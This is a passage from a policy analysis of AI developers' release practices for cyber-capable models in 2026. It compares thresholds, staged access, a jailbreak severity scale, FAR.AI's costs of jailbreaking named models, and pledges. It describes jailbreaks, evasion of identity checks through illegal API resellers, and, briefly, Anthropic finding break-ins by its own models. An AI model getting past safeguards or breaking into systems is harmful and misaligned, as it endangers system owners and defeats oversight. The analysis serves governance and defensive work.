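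Lawfare drew a more radical conclusion from the progress of open models. It argued that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. This is probably right in the long run, but even a temporary delay can be useful. Its value depends on how many serious flaws people fix in the meantime, and repairs are slow.

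### Attacks in the autumn

For most of 2026, the expected wave of attacks did not come. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyberdefence, nevertheless expected AI-enabled attacks to grow, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

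The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave a similar account on 3 November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Linux kernel maintainers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone, and that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC instead reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both this and the earlier statement may be correct. Attackers can use AI more often without exploiting more of the newly discovered flaws, and victims may also have reported the autumn's attacks late. In December the agency published a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

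The attackers did not need Mythos Preview. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", meaning people who resell access to commercial models without permission. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. Some also tried to use Anthropic's public Claude models. The company's *Security* news page summarises a September report on such operations, which Anthropic had disrupted over the previous eight months.

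Glasswing could have had only a limited effect on the autumn's attacks, because it was mainly meant to find unknown flaws and these attackers exploited weaknesses that organisations had left open. Illegal resale also undermines identity checks, because the developer sees the reseller's account and not the person making the request.

Attackers also seem to have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck traced 442 recorded vulnerabilities to the company and knew of two (0.45%) that attackers had exploited by early November. VulnCheck treats the low number as evidence that the flaws were not very useful to attackers. It could equally mean that users installed the fixes before anyone wrote an exploit, as Glasswing was intended to allow.

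### No comparison case

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, so neither the quiet summer nor the rise in attacks shows whether restricting access worked. Without the restriction, the rise might have been larger and come earlier. The summer may have been quiet because attackers were slow to adopt AI for reasons that had nothing to do with Anthropic, much as people may have had little interest in misusing GPT-2 in 2019.

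The same problem affects the record number of fixes. Software makers were already using older models to search their code, OpenAI was giving defenders access to its own models, and the publicity around Mythos Preview may have persuaded many organisations outside Glasswing to start searching their code too. Each could have produced part of the increase.

A partial comparison is possible because Anthropic admitted members in two groups. Between April and early June, about 50 organisations had the model and the roughly 150 that joined later did not. Researchers could compare how many serious flaws each group fixed in those eight weeks and how often attackers exploited each group's software in the following months. The first group was mostly big technology companies with strong security teams, so researchers would also need to adjust for how fast each organisation fixed flaws before April. They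 would need members' records of when they found each flaw, when they released the fix and how many customers installed it, none of which Anthropic's ledger covers for the members' own products.

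## 2026: which release practices developers share

By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models in much the same way. Both judged models' cyber skills against written thresholds, gave vetted defenders a version that blocked fewer requests, and had delayed at least one launch over cyber risk. These similarities don't show that either company felt obliged to follow the practices, and there is much less evidence about their competitors.

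### When a shared habit becomes a norm

A release practice is a norm if most leading developers follow it, they say others should too, and a developer that departs from it faces consequences such as a fine, lost customers or criticism from other developers.

Competitors can also share a practice because they copy one another, not because they see it as a norm. If every hotel in a town offers free breakfast because its neighbours do, one that stopped might lose a few guests, but nobody would accuse it of doing wrong. A hotel that removed its fire doors would be in trouble even if no guest noticed, because other hotels expect it to have them and insurers ask about them. Companies usually stop copying a practice when it no longer benefits them, but they follow a norm despite some inconvenience. The best evidence of whether a shared practice is a norm therefore comes from times when it put a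 developer at a disadvantage.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have arrived at similar practices separately, since both saw their models' skills rising and worried about the same attackers. OpenAI promised trusted access in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

### The developers compared

SpaceXAI is SpaceX's AI division, still called xAI in many documents. The Chinese developers in the table are Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The thresholds for Google and Meta are those of January 2026. A developer marked "Unknown" for a practice may still have it.

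| Developer | Published cyber threshold | Outside testing before release | Restricted version | Verified-user programme | Blocking in the general version | Launch delayed over cyber risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, two tiers of cyber risk | Yes, by governments and security firms | Yes, Mythos | Yes, with three levels | Yes, a weaker model answers instead | Yes, in April and November |
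| OpenAI | Yes, High and Critical | Yes, by governments and security firms | Yes, GPT-6 Cyber | Yes, Daybreak Blue and Red | Yes, trained refusals and classifiers | Yes, Astra in August |
| Google | Yes, Cyber uplift level 1 | Agreed in May to US government tests | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, but weak in an outside test | Unknown |
| Meta | Yes, three harmful outcomes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
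| SpaceXAI | Has a framework, cyber threshold unknown | Agreed in May to US government tests | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, but weak in an outside test | Unknown |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chinese developers | Unknown | Unknown | Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to partners for two weeks | Unknown | DeepSeek's refusals largely failed in a test | Z.ai, by two weeks |

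Written thresholds are the most widespread of these practices. The research group METR introduced the idea of safety policies with such thresholds in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers that had published one by around the end of 2025, including Naver in South Korea and Cohere in Canada. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks. But it described the frameworks as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear rule about who decides.

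The institute also noted that the companies did this as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. If a developer publishes a framework because a law will soon require one, that is little evidence that it feels bound by its competitors' example.

Governments also played a large part in spreading outside testing. *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the agreements the three companies signed in May with CAISI, the US testing centre, cover biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The new participants joined when the government changed its position, which suggests that pressure from other developers was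 not the main reason.

Google has taken part in staged access mainly through Anthropic's program, as a launch partner of Glasswing and a seller of Mythos Preview through its cloud service. It has also used AI to search for flaws itself, and in August 2025 it announced that its agent Big Sleep had found about 20 vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. A developer that runs such searches in-house can help defenders without deciding which outsiders to trust with the tool, but it can search only as much code as it is willing to pay for.

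Besides its thresholds, Meta has published free security tools. One, CodeShield, checks model-written code for insecure patterns. This protects people who use the code, but it does not stop anyone from asking a model for an exploit.

Z.ai's two-week delay is the best sign that staged access has spread beyond the leading American developers, because Z.ai did not belong to their industry group. It was also the weakest form of delay in the table, since Z.ai then published the model's parameters. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that tests AI safeguards, found in its *Security Stress Test* (2026) that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in protections failed almost completely. Better refusals would have helped mainly on DeepSeek's own service.

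### The same words with different meanings

Members of the Frontier Model Forum are working towards common approaches to where thresholds should lie, according to the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*. Its February 2026 report sets out the thresholds of its six members side by side, and they differ enough that the same model could be classified differently under them.

Claude Mythos Preview arrived two months later. The table applies four of the January thresholds to what Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported about the model in April. None of the companies that wrote these thresholds has published a judgement of whether the model meets them.

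| Threshold | What the model must do | Mythos Preview on the April evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person substantial help, beyond other available tools, in discovering valuable new vulnerabilities and automating exploits | Probably met, since Anthropic staff without security training got a working exploit overnight |
| Microsoft, Critical | Give a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or let experts carry out new strategies against hardened targets | Probably met, for the same reason |
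| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a fully patched company network, protected according to best practice, without human help | Not shown, because the simulated network had no active defenders |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets, without human help | Unclear, because outsiders could not check the most important exploits |

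Microsoft and OpenAI both have a level called Critical, but Microsoft's seems much easier to reach. Microsoft's depends on how much a model helps a person, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do alone. Anyone who compares the companies by these labels could therefore mistake Microsoft's lower threshold for a more dangerous model.

The members also use different tests. The Forum listed nine public tests that its members had cited, and none appeared in more than three companies' documents. One of the two tests cited by three companies, SWE-bench Verified, measures programming skills rather than attack skills. The list was incomplete, but it suggests that even two companies with identical thresholds could disagree about whether a model had crossed them.

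To bring thresholds closer together, the Forum suggested that developers first screen models by the computing power used to train them, then compare each new model with a shared reference model. This would be simpler than estimating harm and would at least show whether a model was a real advance. Developers would have to agree on the reference model and keep replacing it.

In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee in June that the latest models were on a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody. That is a reason to think developers could settle such rules in advance. Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 87% a year later, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of its trend, based mostly on exploit tests,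 is better evidence about attack skills. Even a model that far ahead of a known trend was not a complete surprise, and developers had time to agree on more than they did.

### Sharing warnings

The Forum's members also signed a formal agreement in March 2025 to share information about these risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. They tell each other about weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and dangerous capabilities, including skill at cyberattacks. Meserole said that all six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) were party to the agreement, which is voluntary.

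Under the agreement, if OpenAI learns of a new kind of jailbreak, it can warn Anthropic before attackers try it on Claude. The agreement does not cover when a company releases a model or who may use it. SpaceXAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers were not members in June, so a warning might not reach the companies that needed it most.

Outsiders cannot see how much the members share. After the Hugging Face attack, the warning that mattered seems to have been OpenAI's public announcement, since Anthropic found evidence of break-ins by its own models after that announcement. Members may have warned each other privately before then, but no public evidence shows that they did.

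The Forum is also poorly placed to turn good practices into obligations, so someone else would have to make any agreement binding. It is funded by industry and has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole declined to advocate specific laws in the testimony. This probably makes it easier for competitors to talk to one another there.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Fable 5 was suspended in June over a jailbreak that the Commerce Department treated as grounds for a ban, but Anthropic thought the jailbreak had revealed almost nothing new. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had concluded the industry lacked a consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, and that Anthropic was working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

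In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale for grading jailbreaks by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to deploy. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) compared the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security specialists use to rate software flaws. Anthropic had published a draft scale with similar dimensions in July and explained its scoring in detail.

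| Dimension in Anthropic's draft | What raters ask | What scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Results that existing tools also give |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack does it work? | A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack? | A jailbreak that needs an expert in using AI models |
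| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | A confidential finding that took specialists months |

Raters add up the four scores to get a level from 0, for a jailbreak of no concern, to 4, called Critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak gives an attacker no new capability, the level is 0 whatever the other scores would be. Raters may raise the level, for example if the company cannot fix the problem soon, but may not lower it.

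Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers greatly and received a high rating. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw, so attackers no longer need the model to find it.

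By this reasoning, the jailbreak behind the June ban would probably also rate 0, if Anthropic was right that eight other models could produce the same demonstration. This is a sensible way to judge what an attacker gained from the demonstration, but it is less useful for judging what the technique might make possible next, which may have been what worried officials. Raters can raise the level to allow for this, but that depends on their judgement, so the company and the government may disagree again.

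Ratings on a scale that compares each jailbreak with existing tools also depend on what other developers release. When a capable model with poor safeguards comes onto the market, attackers have more options, so a jailbreak of a well-protected model may rate lower. This comparison makes sense in an emergency, when officials want to know whether withdrawing one model would protect anyone. It is a weaker basis for a norm, because one careless developer could make everyone else's failures look less serious.

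Researchers also need somewhere to report the jailbreaks they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argued that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to do this, and that laboratories disputed how severe the reported jailbreaks were. One of its writers runs FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks and therefore has a stake in how companies handle reports. A common severity scale should help with the disputes, but not with the lack of reporting channels.

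### A floor for safeguards

FAR.AI has proposed a more demanding common rule. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on most harmful requests ranged from $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300.

Alongside these results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of known kinds of attack that a leading model should withstand. The list includes only attacks against which at least one developer already had a working defence, so a company that falls short cannot claim that nobody knows how to stop them. FAR.AI stressed that meeting the standard does not prove a model is secure, and it planned to raise the standard as attacks and defences improve.

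FAR.AI suggested that governments could require the models they buy to meet the standard. Developers that ignored it could then lose government sales, without a new law on releases. The proposal is good partly because it is modest. It holds other companies to what the most careful ones already do, and outsiders can check whether they comply without access to internal records.

The argument for a common standard is that an attacker refused by one model will try another, so everyone's security depends on the least protected leading model. This holds only if that model is capable enough to help, since breaking into a model that cannot write exploits gives an attacker little. For cyber risk, a standard should probably demand more of models that score well on tests such as ExploitBench and less of the rest.

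A minimum standard also needs to check that models answer harmless requests, since a developer could otherwise pass by refusing everything. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold when users try common tricks. Defenders who lost time to false alarms in 2026 would probably value the measurement of harmless requests answered at least as much as that of harmful requests refused.

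### Pledges without penalties

Developers made several promises in the autumn. On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explained that "super intelligence" here refers broadly to AI and is President Trump's preferred term. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Paris Call for AI Safety followed in November, and the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, came in early December.

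| Pledge | Signatories that reports named | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| Paris Call | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral | Ways to shut systems down, among other things |
| Dumfries House Principles | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia | Ten general principles for responsible development |

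Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in every row. They also have the fullest record of staged access, so the pledges seem to reflect which companies were already willing to stage access more than they changed any company's behaviour. The press accounts describe the pledges as general promises about safety, not rules on who may use a model's cyber capabilities.

Critics said that the promises lacked force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the White House's terms for companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA made a similar complaint about the Paris document. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported that the Ditchley Foundation, the non-profit that drafted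 the Dumfries principles, described them as creating "a human-centred approach", a phrase to which few companies would object. However, Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* that the administration was considering making the White House accord binding.

In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a standing organisation for safety standards by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could act quickly and would have technical knowledge that most governments lack. But its founders would be writing rules for themselves and their competitors, and would be tempted to choose standards they already meet.

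### What pulls developers apart

Restrictions cost developers money, and customers can leave, as Hugging Face did in July when its usual model refused to help. European banks that could not get Mythos became potential customers for Mistral. Competition can also support staged access, because vetted defenders are valuable customers and a verification programme lets developers sell to them. Such programmes are therefore more likely to last than delays, which bring in no revenue.

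OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements when a competitor is less careful. This clause protects OpenAI from being the only careful company in the market, but it also means that if one developer abandons a shared practice, OpenAI could follow. A practice that each developer keeps only while the others do can disappear quickly.

An open-weight release puts more pressure on other developers to loosen restrictions than an ordinary competitor does, because nobody can reverse it. Each one also weakens the case for restricting closed models of similar ability. If open models match Mythos Preview at building exploits during 2027, Anthropic will find it hard to justify blocking that work in a paid product, and it may be right to stop blocking it.

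Developers could resist these pressures more easily if someone outside the industry punished departures from shared practices. So far, though, the US government has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, which did best in FAR.AI's test, and there is no public record of a similar step against Google or SpaceXAI, which did much worse. Officials acted because they were worried about the most capable models, but other developers could reasonably conclude that strong capabilities are more likely to lead to restrictions than weak safeguards are.

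### The risk of agreeing

A firm agreement between developers is itself risky under antitrust law. American law generally lets competitors behave alike but forbids them to agree to limit what they sell. Two hotel chains can each decide to close rooms for repairs, but if they agree to close them at the same time, a court may suspect a plan to raise prices, even if the rooms needed repair. A court could see an agreement to hold back powerful AI models in much the same way.

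On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

Public statements seem weak evidence of a secret agreement, because executives can favour the same policy without promising one another anything. The shared limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November would be more exposed to a lawsuit alleging collusion, because competitors would have to agree on how capable their products may become.

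The companies disagreed about how much legal protection they needed. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Meserole had made a smaller request in June, for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

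Guidance would probably be enough for exchanging warnings about jailbreaks, which helps companies improve their products and takes nothing away from customers. Companies would want firmer protection before agreeing with one another to delay a release, because a delay keeps a product off the market.

Antitrust law may also make a norm harder for outsiders to recognise. The visible sign of a norm is that developers tell one another what to do and penalise those who refuse, but a plaintiff could present that behaviour as evidence of a cartel. Lawyers will therefore prefer that each company announce its own policy, for its own reasons, without mentioning competitors. Outsiders might then see only separate decisions even where a real norm exists.

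### Two readings of the record

The first evidence for a common practice is that Anthropic and OpenAI moved a long way towards each other. In April, Anthropic invited a small group to use Mythos Preview, and OpenAI criticised anyone who would pick winners. By November, Anthropic accepted applications from individuals, while OpenAI reserved its most permissive models for approved organisations. They started from opposing principles and ended with similar systems, which suggests that careful developers tend to find the same solution.

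OpenAI and Anthropic also kept to the practice when it hurt them. OpenAI held back Astra while competitors were selling strong models, and Anthropic limited its own employees' use of a new model in November. Both have said that other developers should act similarly. *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) reported that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, had called for common standards in July, and OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits four months later. Z.ai then provided an example from outside the two companies. Norms often start with a few leaders, and coordinated disclosure works largely because security researchers expect it of one another.

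The opposing argument is that each company still makes all the important decisions itself. It sets its own threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, and decides when its safeguards are good enough. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, and OpenAI narrowed its reading of a rule on internal use. Neither company needed anyone's permission, and neither appears to have lost much as a result. In July, the Future of Life Institute, which cannot compel Anthropic to act, urged it to reverse changes in the latest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

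Much of the similarity in developers' release practices can also be explained without a shared norm. Laws encouraged companies to publish frameworks, government agreements brought in testers, and sales to defenders help pay for verification. If those incentives changed, companies might change their practices too.

The evidence supports the first reading best for written thresholds and outside testing, which several developers share, though governments are partly responsible for that. The evidence is much weaker for restricted versions and verified users, where the known examples come mainly from two companies. Delays fit the second reading, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai have each held back a model over cyber risk, but each set the length of its own delay.
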